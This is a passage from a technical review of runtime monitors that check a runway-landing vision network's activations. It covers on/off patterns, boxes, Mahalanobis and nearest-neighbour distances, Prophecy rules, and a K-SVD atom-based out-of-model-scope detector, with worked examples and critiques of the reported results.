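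Choosing which layer to monitor is a further difficulty, because the layer where a probe is most accurate may hold activations that no longer affect the network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, the same general type of network as Valentin and colleagues' landing network, to count black shapes on a grid. Instead of removing activations, they copied those at a shape in a two-shape picture to the same shape in a picture where it was alone. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although a probe could recover the count there only poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer.

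Whether this disqualifies a monitor depends on what its designers want to claim. A feature that the network ignores can still be a good warning sign, as the null-space scores demonstrate. If heavy cloud usually accompanies errors, a monitor that reads c will catch some of them. But the link may disappear at another airport or in another season, and the monitor provides no evidence that the network based its answer on the runway. Valentin and colleagues want to show that it did. They estimate how much the landing network relies on each feature from the weights of its last step and the feature's typical strength. Because the last step is so small, its weights are better evidence than those of an earlier layer would be, but the estimates have not been tested by ablation, which the paper leaves for future work.

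### Whether the image or the network is at fault

If engineers expect an edge in a patch and find the state (0, 0), the patch may contain no visible edge, perhaps because of fog or a dirty lens, or it may contain a clear edge that the network failed to respond to. Dario and colleagues object to using activations to detect unfamiliar data because of this ambiguity. Activations mix information about the image with the model's interpretation of it, so an anomaly could come from either. They would reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for checks on the input and call every monitor of activations or outputs a monitor of model scope.

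An unreliable prediction should be rejected whatever the cause, but the cause affects what should happen next. A second camera helps if the first has a dirty lens, but not if the network fails on a certain type of runway, because the same network would process the new picture. Ferreira and colleagues note that cleaning up an image, such as by removing haze, also requires knowing what went wrong. After the flight, a dirty lens calls for maintenance, while a failure on a type of runway calls for new training data.

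An input monitor can narrow down the possible causes. If it also reports very few edges in the image, the camera is probably faulty. If it reports nothing unusual, the problem is more likely to be in the network, but this conclusion is tentative because simple image statistics miss many changes in content.

### Errors that affect the model and its monitor alike

In the toy network, a measures the network's response to an edge, not the edge itself. Suppose a straight road with white borders also produces a = 1. The state is then (1, 0), the same as for a runway. The head gives a score of 2, and the internal monitor, which checks that a is high, accepts it. A single error in the early layers has caused both the model and the monitor to fail.

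The same applies to the confident wrong answer that passed every input and output check, in which the network predicted a runway 9 pixels wide instead of 10. An internal monitor would catch the error if the features the network normally uses were weak or missing. But if the network responded strongly to real edges and markings and placed them slightly too close together, the monitor would find all the expected features and accept the answer. Checking for features is therefore much better at detecting a missing or unrecognised runway than at detecting a small measurement error.

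Dario and colleagues expect monitors tied to a model to be more sensitive to disturbances that affect the model, and their tests on corrupted images support this. They recommend an input monitor as a first filter, although Ferreira and colleagues note that a network's failures are hard to anticipate without inspecting the network. A bad image can affect both kinds of monitor, so the most independent check comes from another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that compare a network's output with laser measurements, and consider such checks very powerful for geometric tasks. Landing is a geometric task, so it could use such a check if the aircraft still has another working sensor.

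### Whether rules on activations can express a safety requirement

Traditional safety monitors enforce rules that experts derive by analyzing hazards. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers turn this requirement into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Every quantity in the rule has a physical meaning, and it is clear how breaking the rule could lead to harm.

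Dario and colleagues call rules on neuron values or layer activations "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". Given the rule "activation 212 must stay below 0.7", for example, a safety engineer could not say what activation 212 measures, why 0.7 is the limit, or what would happen to the aircraft if the activation exceeded it.

Valentin and colleagues accept that single activations in large transformers rarely have a clear meaning, so they split each activation vector into a few learned directions, called atoms, and look at the image patches where each atom is strongest. Some atoms respond to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac or the horizon. A rule could then require runway features to be present before the system uses the predicted corners, and a certification reviewer could check the patches to judge whether the atoms' names fit.

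This largely answers the charge of opacity, although people supply the names afterwards and can get them wrong. Valentin and colleagues separate runway features from features of visual style by checking which atoms are about equally active in pictures from four sources. They acknowledge that the method would misclassify an atom as a runway feature if it responds to a quirk that all four sources share, such as clear skies. The charge of being uninformative is harder to answer. The factory robot's rule follows from the physics of braking, but no comparable calculation shows how many metres of error in the aircraft's position to expect when an edge feature is missing. That link can only come from measuring how often the network is wrong when the feature is missing.

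Dario and colleagues object to rules that people write for activations, not to internal monitoring as such. Their landing experiment includes a monitor that learns the usual range of activations from correct predictions and rejects anything outside it, without naming any activation.

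## Monitors that compare activations with those seen in training

Engineers can build an internal monitor without knowing what any activation means. After training, they run the training images through the network again, record the activations at a chosen layer and keep a compact summary of them. In operation, the monitor compares each new activation vector with the summary and rejects the prediction if they differ too much. The methods differ mainly in what they keep: which units were active, the range of each activation, the averages and spread, or the recorded vectors themselves.

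These methods rely on similar inputs producing similar activations. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) assumes that, in a classifier's layers close to the output, images of the same class have similar activations and images of different classes have different ones.

### On/off patterns

The monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed keeps the least information. It suits layers whose units replace negative values with zero. A unit counts as on (1) if its activation is above zero and off (0) otherwise, so a layer of six units produces a pattern such as 110010. The method has four steps:

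1. Run every training image through the network and drop the images that it classifies wrongly.
2. Add the on/off pattern of each remaining image to the set for its class.
3. In operation, compare the new pattern with the set for the class that the network predicts. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ.
4. Warn if the distance to the nearest stored pattern is above a threshold γ.

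Suppose the set for one class contains 110010 and 110011, and γ is 1. The new pattern 110110 differs from 110010 only in the fourth position, so the monitor accepts it. The pattern 001101 differs from 110010 in all six positions and from 110011 in five, so the monitor rejects it. This monitor accepts 12 of the 64 possible patterns.

Real sets contain far too many patterns to check one by one. Cheng and colleagues store them as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one unit at a time and merge branches with the same result. In the example, both stored patterns begin with 11001, so the diagram can ignore the sixth unit. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, even after the threshold has added many more patterns. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for larger layers the team monitors only the units that most affect the score of the predicted class.

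The original test used a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The monitor watched the 40 units of the last hidden layer. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Threshold γ | Images rejected | Rejections that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

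Cheng and colleagues emphasise the setting γ = 2. At this setting the monitor rarely gives a warning, and nearly a third of its warnings are justified, but it misses 84% of the errors.

The team also tested the method on German traffic signs, monitoring 21 of the 84 units in one layer and only for stop signs. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of warnings that coincided with a misclassification rose from 10% to 55%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 240 images, in which case 55% would be six misclassifications among eleven warnings.

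A warning means with certainty that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within the threshold distance γ of the new one. Cheng and colleagues expect this certainty to make certification easier, because it does not depend on probabilities that may change once a car is on the road. However, it applies only to the training set, and even at γ = 2 most of the warnings on MNIST were for correct predictions.

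### Boxes

On/off patterns treat an activation of 0.01 and one of 50 as the same. Henzinger and colleagues keep more detail by storing the lowest and highest value each unit takes in training. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects a prediction if the new activation vector lies outside it. A box needs two numbers per unit, however many training images there are, and checking a vector takes two comparisons per unit.

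The main weakness of a box is that it can accept combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Suppose a layer has two units and the training points are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.4). The box covers 0.2 to 0.9 for the first activation and 0.1 to 0.4 for the second, so it accepts the corner (0.2, 0.4), although in training the second activation was high only when the first was high too. The number of corners doubles with every added unit. A box for 40 units has about 1.1 trillion corners, and the activations from MNIST's 60,000 training images can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a vector inside the box may have nothing in common with the training data, although a vector outside it is certainly new.

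They reduce the problem by sorting each class's activation vectors into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction if the vector lies in any box of the predicted class. With one box per training point, the corner (0.2, 0.4) would be outside, but so would the vectors of almost every new image, so the number of clusters is a compromise between excluding empty regions and accepting new images.

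More elaborate shapes can also exclude the corner. An octagon also limits the sum and difference of each pair of activations. In the example, the first activation minus the second is 0.1 for one training point and 0.5 for the other. At the corner it is −0.2, so an octagon rejects it. However, the number of limits grows with the square of the number of units. In a test on MNIST, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, whereas boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more and raised fewer false alarms. The extra layers may explain part of the boxes' advantage. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also settles on boxes after a preliminary look at other shapes, partly because boxes need little memory to store and little computation to check.

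Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor mainly on new kinds of object. They trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and then showed them images from all the classes, so every answer about an untrained class was wrong. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. The pattern monitor was slower on MNIST, and it ran out of memory when the team tried to store the state of every unit in an 84-unit layer.

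The monitor of activation ranges in Dario and colleagues' 2026 landing experiment is of this type.

### Distances from the training data

Patterns and boxes give a yes or no answer, while a distance measures how unusual a vector is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance, which also appears in monitors of image statistics, to activations. For a classifier, the score of an activation vector h is

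D²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average training vector of class c, and Σ describes how the activations vary together within classes. A high score means that h is far from every class.

Two points are too few to estimate Σ, so suppose that many training points lie around the line from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.4), with an average of (0.55, 0.25), variances of 0.125 and 0.025, and a covariance of 0.0525. The positive covariance means the two activations tend to rise together. D² is then about 1 for each of the two original points and about 31 for the corner (0.2, 0.4), so a monitor with any reasonable threshold rejects that corner, even though it lies inside the box.

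The same formula can fail if the training data do not form a single cloud. If all the points lie in two tight groups at the ends of the line, the empty midpoint (0.55, 0.25) scores 0, the most normal score possible.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape. They store the training vectors and measure the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest one:

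r_k(z) = ‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖, with z = h / ‖h‖

Dividing h by its length ‖h‖ keeps only its direction. Without this step, and with k = 1, the corner is 0.30 from the nearest of the two training points and the midpoint is 0.38 from each, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects both the corner and the midpoint. After the division, the two training points are only 0.05 apart, because they lie in almost the same direction. The corner still stands out, at 0.63 from the nearest one, but the midpoint is within 0.01 of a training point, so the monitor accepts it.

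In their original experiments, both teams used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar test images. Lee and colleagues then showed the network pictures of house numbers. A monitor based on the largest softmax value rejected 32% of them, and one based on the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Slightly altering each image to bring it closer to the nearest class raised the Mahalanobis monitor's rejection rate to 92%, and also combining scores from several layers raised it to 96%. The alteration needs extra passes through the network for every image.

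Sun and colleagues tested the monitors on five sets of unfamiliar images. On average, the nearest-neighbour monitor wrongly accepted 29% of the images and the Mahalanobis monitor 38%, so the Mahalanobis monitor did no better than the energy score computed from the output. Results varied widely between sets. The Mahalanobis monitor did better than the nearest-neighbour monitor on house numbers, accepting 9% compared with 28%, but worse on a set of photographs of places, accepting 84% compared with 48%.

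*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared such scores on a larger benchmark and found the reverse ranking. The benchmark used 44 networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each monitor wrongly accepted, averaged over all the networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. The threshold was again set to accept 95% of familiar images.

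| Score | Computed from | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Output | 53.0% |
| Largest softmax value | Output | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Activations | 42.5% |
| Combined score of Wang and colleagues | Both | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis after division by length | Activations | 34.9% |

The plain Mahalanobis score accepted 20% of unfamiliar images on the best network and 96% on the worst. Müller and Hein trace much of this variation between networks to the length of the activation vectors. The formula assumes that every class has the same spread, but in many networks some classes have much longer and more variable vectors than others. A short vector then gives an unfamiliar image a low score. Black or single-colour images often have short vectors, and on three networks the plain score failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial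 images. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the score reduced the failures to zero and improved the average results on 41 of the 44 networks.

Activation distances therefore detect unfamiliar images better, on average, than output scores do, but the best of them still accepts about one in three unfamiliar images. These figures do not measure how many errors a monitor catches on familiar images.

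### Monitors that tolerate small disturbances

A monitor that compares activations with those seen in training can raise alarms over trivial changes. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a vehicle on a laboratory race track whose network uses camera images to compute points to steer towards. Although the training data were sufficient for driving, slight changes in the light during the day could push activations just outside the recorded patterns or ranges, and some monitors raised false alarms on about 1% of images.

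Cheng's solution is to record both the activations that each training image produced and those it could have produced after a small disturbance. The engineer chooses the maximum disturbance Δ and the layer where it occurs, which can be the input. For each training image, the method then calculates lower and upper bounds on each monitored activation.

For example, suppose a unit computes h = 2x₁ − x₂ and a training image gives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, so h is 0.6. If each x can change by up to 0.1, the lowest value of h is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. A box monitor extends its range to include both values. A pattern monitor checks whether the two bounds lie on different sides of zero. If the bounds for the fourth unit of the pattern 110010 do, the monitor stores 110?10, which accepts that unit in either state. A Hamming threshold of 1 would let any one of the six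 units change, including units that no small disturbance could switch.

The resulting monitor is guaranteed never to reject an input that is within Δ of a training example in every component. This guarantee prevents one kind of false alarm but does not ensure that the monitor detects anything. The calculated bounds can also be wider than the range of possible values. If two units both output x, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats their ranges separately gives −2Δ to 2Δ. Over many layers, this excess can make the monitor accept almost every input.

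On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the tolerant version reduced this to 0.125%. At an assumed ten images per second, the time between false alarms would rise from about 16 seconds to 80. Cheng reports that the tolerant version still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but gives no detection figures and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some other monitors in the same tests had no false alarms because they rarely raised any alarm.

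### Rules learned from right and wrong predictions

Patterns, boxes and distances all describe normal activations, usually without using examples of failure. Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, can learn from both. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe rules of the form

σ(h) ⇒ P

where σ is a list of conditions on activations and P is a property of the output, such as "the prediction is correct". The conditions can be on/off states, as in the monitor of Cheng and colleagues, or numerical limits.

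To build a monitor, engineers run labelled images through the network, record the activations at a layer and mark each prediction as correct or incorrect. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree. It finds the activation and cut-off that best separate correct from incorrect predictions, splits the images into two groups, and repeats this within each group. Each path through the tree that ends in a group of only correct or only incorrect predictions becomes a rule. In operation, the monitor applies the tree for each layer to the new activations and takes a majority vote. It tags the prediction as correct, incorrect or, if the vote is tied, uncertain.

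Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues were the first to test Prophecy as a monitor, in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024). Their network misclassified about one in five CIFAR-10 test images. At first, Prophecy caught only 4.9% of these errors. The network had made few errors on the training images, so Prophecy had few to learn from. When the team balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions in Prophecy's training data, it caught 74% of the errors, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 17.9% of correct predictions.

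The same study tested SelfChecker, which works more like a distance monitor. At each layer, SelfChecker finds the class whose training activations make the new ones most probable. It raises an alarm if most of the layers point to a different class from the one that the network predicts. Expressed as shares of all inputs, the results are:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
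|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy, original examples | 0.009 | 0.177 | 0.019 |
| Prophecy, balanced examples | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.142 |
| SelfChecker | 0.125 | 0.070 | 0.024 |

The network's error rate varies from 18.6% to 20.4% between the rows, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, SelfChecker caught most of the errors with about a sixth as many false alarms as the balanced version of Prophecy. But it was much slower, taking 1,353 seconds to check the test set, or about 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 26 seconds in total for Prophecy. SelfChecker would be too slow for a landing camera that takes 30 images per second.

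Unlike the other monitors, Prophecy can sometimes prove a rule. In one example from Gopinath and colleagues, a rule for the digit 5 in a small MNIST network covers 81% of the fives in the training set. A solver took 15 seconds to prove that the network outputs "5" for every input that satisfies the rule and stays within the pixel and activation ranges of the supporting training images. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver could rule out only six of the nine other digits before it ran out of time. The proof for the digit 5 covers images that nobody tested, but it doesn't show that the output is correct, since a badly written 3 that meets the same conditions would also be classified as "5".

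Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. CLIP had to distinguish cars from trucks and was right on 98% of 5,173 images. They chose 400 images that it classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong, and recorded 263,168 activations for each. One of the resulting rules predicts an error if

- activation 139,445 is at most −1.788,
- activation 100,732 is above 0.415, and
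- activation 72,927 is above −1.138.

Every prediction that met these conditions was wrong on the training images, but only 36% were wrong on new images. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 wrong predictions, so picking images at random would have found errors 33% of the time. The main rule for correct predictions selected predictions that were correct 67% of the time, the same as in the whole test set. With so many activations and so few errors, the algorithm can easily find conditions that separate the training examples by chance. Gopinath and colleagues present these results as an initial investigation and think the rules show potential, but the test figures give little support for that view.

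### Choosing the layer, the threshold and the training examples

The pattern and box monitors usually watch layers close to the output, where activations should represent the features that matter for the decision. Earlier layers can be better for detecting unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at several depths of one network and found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar scenes and adversarial images better than the final one. One likely reason is that a classifier gradually discards details that do not help it tell its own classes apart, and those details may show that an image is unusual.

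The MNIST results of Henzinger and colleagues fit this explanation. For networks trained on most of the digits, monitoring the last hidden layer was enough to detect the remaining digits. For networks trained on only a few digits, combining several layers worked better than using any single layer. Their monitor accepts a prediction only if every layer accepts it, so adding a layer can only increase the number of alarms. Lee and colleagues instead take a weighted sum of the layers' scores and learn the weights from validation images, so a layer that does not help gets a weight near zero.

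Engineers generally set the threshold on familiar data, because they cannot know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The usual research setting, which accepts 95% of familiar images, is far too strict for a landing system. At 30 images per second, it would reject three good predictions every two seconds. A looser threshold rejects fewer good predictions but misses more unfamiliar images, as the MNIST results for on/off patterns illustrate. Engineers can similarly loosen a box monitor by enlarging each box by a fixed percentage. In an MNIST test with five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues found this value from the test images, so a real project would need separate data to choose it.

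The choice of training examples matters in several ways:

- **Errors in the training set.** If a monitor records the activations behind wrong predictions as normal, it may accept similar errors later. Henzinger and colleagues found that leaving out misclassified images reduced the number of misses.
- **Extreme examples.** A single faulty picture can stretch a box permanently. If one training image gives the second activation in the earlier example a value of 3, the accepted range grows from 0.1–0.4 to 0.1–3. A nearest-neighbour monitor is less sensitive to such an image if k is large, because one stray point cannot supply all the neighbours. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on CIFAR-10.
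- **Too few examples.** The traffic-sign collection has fewer than 1,000 training images per class. This was not enough for the boxes to cover the normal range, so the team used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

A landing network predicts coordinates rather than classes, so its monitor cannot keep a separate summary for each class. A single box would have to cover the activations for runways seen from 3 miles away and from just above the threshold, and it may be too wide to be useful. A natural remedy would be to cluster the training images by their activations, or group them by distance from the runway, and give each group its own box.

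### Alarms without a diagnosis

An alarm from any of these monitors means the activations are unusual or resemble those of past errors, but it does not show what is wrong. A box monitor can report which activation left its usual range, but not what that activation represents. A Mahalanobis distance combines hundreds of differences into one number. A nearest-neighbour monitor can retrieve the most similar training images for a person to inspect, but it does not identify which difference matters. Prophecy's rules are exact and easy to check by computer, but Dario and colleagues' objection to opaque rules on activations also applies to them.

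The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which cannot be determined from the alarm alone. Ferreira and colleagues point out that if an object belongs to none of the network's classes, the system should not rely on getting a better answer. The same high distance could result from a dirty lens or from something new but harmless, such as fresh paint beside the runway. When the cause is unknown, the only safe response is the most cautious one, which on a landing approach may mean breaking off the approach.

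An alarm would be more useful if it identified a missing runway feature, such as the threshold markings that some of Valentin and colleagues' atoms respond to.

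## Monitors that check for named features

In their 2026 landing study, Valentin and colleagues split the landing network's activations into learned directions called atoms. Their monitor checks whether a few dozen of these atoms are active for each image and rejects the network's prediction if too few are. It can also report which runway features are missing.

The team built the landing network by further training DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, on LARDv2, a newer collection of runway approach images. For comparison, they also trained the same design from random weights. They trained each version five times, and the ± figures below show the spread between runs. Every training image was a crop containing the runway, like those an earlier runway-finding stage would supply. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so the team painted a small coloured block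 in one corner of those images to indicate which runway the network should locate.

### Splitting activations into atoms

The method assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that any one patch contains only a few features. A patch's vector of 384 activations, z, is then approximately

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

where each atom d is a direction of length 1 and x is its strength in this patch. At most eight of the 512 strengths may differ from zero.

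Neither the atoms nor the strengths are known in advance. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, developed for signal processing, finds both by alternating between two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and find the strengths. A procedure called matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest inner product with the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats with the remainder until it has used eight atoms.
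2. Improve each atom in turn. For all the vectors that use the atom, subtract the contributions of the other atoms, then replace the atom with the single direction that best fits what is left.

The landing study ran K-SVD on about 237,000 vectors from 47,472 images. Each image supplied five vectors, one summarising the whole image and the four patch vectors with the most weight in the prediction. Without this selection, background patches would have dominated the atoms, because they outnumber relevant patches by almost a hundred to one. Eight atoms accounted for more than 90% of the variance in vectors kept out of the fitting.

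Matching pursuit can reproduce a vector closely and still pick the wrong atoms. Suppose a network has two activations and three atoms: a runway edge (1, 0), a threshold marking (0, 1) and grass (0.6, 0.8). A patch with the vector (1, 1) is exactly one edge plus one marking. But matching pursuit picks grass first, because its inner product with the patch is 1.4, compared with 1 for each of the others. This leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12), so it picks the edge next, with a strength of only 0.16. These two atoms reproduce over 99% of the vector's squared length, but a monitor using them would report grass, a faint edge and no marking.

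The mistake occurs because the marking and grass atoms point in similar directions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, which describes the fast version of K-SVD used in the landing study, give a condition under which a unique set of k atoms is recoverable:

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

Here μ is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two atoms. For k = 8, μ must be below 1/15, so every pair of atoms must be within about four degrees of a right angle. This is possible in principle, since the theoretical lower limit on μ for 512 atoms in 384 dimensions is about 0.026. However, the same paper reports that K-SVD by default produces atoms much closer to parallel. When the condition fails, the right atoms may still be recoverable, but recovery is no longer guaranteed. The landing study does not report μ for its atoms.

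### Content and style

LARDv2 contains images from four sources: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite pictures from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. All four show runways from the approach path, but with different colours, textures and rendering. Valentin and colleagues call an atom "content" if it is about equally active in all four sources, and "style" if it is active mainly in one or two.

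For each atom, they compute its activation rate in each source, which is the share of patches where its strength is not zero. They then divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation (CV). Two invented atoms show the difference:

| | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.11 |
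| Atom B | 12% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4.0% | 1.16 |

Atoms with a CV below the median count as content and the rest as style, so atom A would probably be content and atom B style. The labels do not depend on how well the network predicts corners, so the team can check separately whether the predictions rely on content.

When the team checked the labels by eye, the content atoms matched parts of the runway scene, while the style atoms matched rendering artefacts and background textures. The published pictures show only four atoms of each kind, and the team describes the selection as slightly curated, so they are weak evidence about the other 504.

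Splitting at the median also labels half of the atoms as content whatever the network has learned, so even a network that had learned only the style of its four sources would have 256 content atoms. The label means only that an atom is more evenly active than the median atom. An evenly active atom also need not be specific to runways. It could respond to a horizon, for example, which appears in many images without a runway. Valentin and colleagues call the median a simple choice, and they list a formal specification of which atoms should be content as a step towards certification.

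### How much the prediction relies on content

An atom can affect the prediction only if its direction lines up with the weights that the network's last step uses to score patches. The reliance score of atom j combines this alignment with how often and how strongly the atom is active:

scoreⱼ = ‖W dⱼ‖ × P(xⱼ ≠ 0) × E(|xⱼ| given xⱼ ≠ 0)

W contains the last step's weights for the four corners, P is the share of patches where the atom is active, and E is its average strength in those patches. An atom with an alignment of 0.5 that is active in 4% of patches at an average strength of 2 scores 0.5 × 0.04 × 2 = 0.04. The share of reliance on content is the total score of all content atoms divided by the total score of all atoms.

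| | Pretrained network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Median test error | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean test error | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Reliance on content | 82% ± 5 | 80% ± 4 |

Valentin and colleagues suggest that the focus on content explains why both networks do well on test images. But they acknowledge that it cannot explain why one does much better than the other, since the two shares are statistically indistinguishable. A reviewer with only the reliance figures could not tell which network makes larger errors.

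A share of about 80% may also be less impressive than it looks. Atoms that are active more often score higher, and style atoms are by definition inactive or less active in some of the sources. So 50% may be the wrong baseline, even though half of the atoms are content. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are four sources of equal size and that all atoms have the same strength and the same alignment with the last step. Every content atom is active in 5% of patches in all four sources, and every style atom is active in 5% of patches in only one. The content atoms are then active four times as often overall, so their share is 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, although the last step is no more aligned with them than with style atoms. Real style atoms are less extreme, and the true baseline could be higher or lower. Recomputing the share with random weights in place of W would measure it.

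The reliance score can also be high for atoms that have no effect on the prediction. The last step applies a softmax to the patch scores, so only the differences between them matter. An atom that is equally strong in every patch can have a high reliance score without moving the predicted corners, because it raises all the patch scores by the same amount. An ablation test would show that such an atom has no effect.

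### The OOMS score

The monitor needs one decision per image, but the network produces 256 patch vectors. The OOMS (out-of-model-scope) detector combines them as follows:

1. For each corner k, average the patch vectors using the weights αₚₖ with which the network located that corner: sₖ = Σₚ αₚₖ zₚ. Patches that did not influence the corner barely count.
2. Average the four results into a single vector s.
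3. Use matching pursuit to split s into at most eight atoms. Set aⱼ to 1 if atom j is one of them and to 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the probability that the image is in scope:

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The monitor rejects the prediction if p is below a threshold. The formula is a logistic regression with two restrictions. The constant b cannot be positive, so an image with none of the relevant atoms gets a probability of at most one half. The weights β cannot be negative, so an active atom can never lower this probability. The team fitted b and β to examples of acceptable and unacceptable images, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, so a reviewer has only a short list of atoms to inspect.

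With invented values of b = −3 and weights of 2.0 for threshold markings, 1.5 for tarmac edges and 0.8 for the horizon, the scores are:

| Active atoms | b + Σβa | p |
|---|---|---|
| Markings, edges, horizon | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Markings, edges | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Horizon only | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| None of the three | −3.0 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor rejects the images in the last two rows and can report that the markings and edges are missing.

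The design has some weaknesses. If the network locates three corners properly and misses the fourth, the average in step 2 still contains plenty of runway features, so the image may pass. The average could hide the 184-metre error in the same way, because that error had two good corners and two bad ones. If an atom is active mainly when the network fails, the monitor cannot count it as evidence against an image, because the atom's weight cannot be negative. With a limit of eight atoms, a strong but irrelevant feature can also take the place of a weaker runway feature.

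### What the detector detects

Valentin and colleagues made the unacceptable examples by cropping the test images so that all four runway corners were outside the frame, and used the ordinary test crops as acceptable examples. They fitted the detector on 70% of the examples and tested it on the other 30%. With λ = 300, the detector used 34 ± 6 of the 512 atoms and had an AUROC of 0.96 ± 0.01. Of the selected atoms, 78% ± 8 were content atoms.

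This is good evidence that a few dozen atoms can show whether the crop contains a runway. A crop without one is a realistic fault, because the runway finder may select the wrong part of the picture. The network will still output four corners when this happens.

But the test did not measure how well the detector catches errors on images that do contain the runway. It counted every image in the ordinary test set as acceptable, including the long tail of images on which the network places corners badly and those with small but dangerous errors of a few pixels. The detector therefore learned to accept these images, and rejecting one in the test would have lowered its AUROC.

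Parallel runways are a more serious example. If the network fails to detect the coloured block and locates the left runway instead of the right one, its weights fall on real markings and edges. The detector would find all the features it checks for and would probably accept the prediction, even though the aircraft would be lining up with the wrong runway.

The detector's name can obscure this limitation. When Guérin and colleagues introduced the term "out of model scope" in 2022, they meant inputs on which the model is wrong. In the landing study, it means inputs for which the model's activations lack the content features that the last step uses. The wrong parallel runway is therefore out of scope under the 2022 definition but in scope under the newer one. The reverse could be true of a correct prediction based on unusual cues, such as runway lights in haze. The team could test the detector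 against the 2022 definition without new images. They already know the error on every test image, so they could set a tolerance, such as two pixels, and compute how well the OOMS score separates errors above it from those below.

Even for missing runways, an AUROC of 0.96 makes it hard to choose a threshold. If the scores for good images and for crops without a runway followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of good images would catch about 80% of the crops. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce this to about 56%. At 30 images per second, even a 1% rate would produce a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

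The 78% share of content atoms has the same problem as the reliance score. Valentin and colleagues compare it with the 50% expected from a random pick, but the fitting favours atoms that are active in every source, because the penalty on β is the same whether an atom helps in one source or in four. With a weaker penalty, the detector selects more atoms and the share falls towards 50%.

The team also fitted the atoms on activations from the test images, including the acceptable images later used to evaluate the detector. The resulting bias is probably small, because 237,000 vectors are plenty for estimating 512 directions. But the study provides no evidence on how well the atoms describe an airport that wasn't used to fit them. On an aircraft, the monitor would have to work at such airports, so a stricter test would fit the atoms on training images and hold back whole airports for the evaluation.

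### How named features compare with other monitors

Valentin and colleagues ran no other monitor on the same images, so the study cannot show whether a simpler method would also reach 0.96. One obvious candidate is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the vector s. Another is a measure of how widely the weights αₚₖ spread over the image, since a network that finds no corner may have no patch to concentrate them on. The team argues that OOMS complements such monitors because it also reports what is missing.

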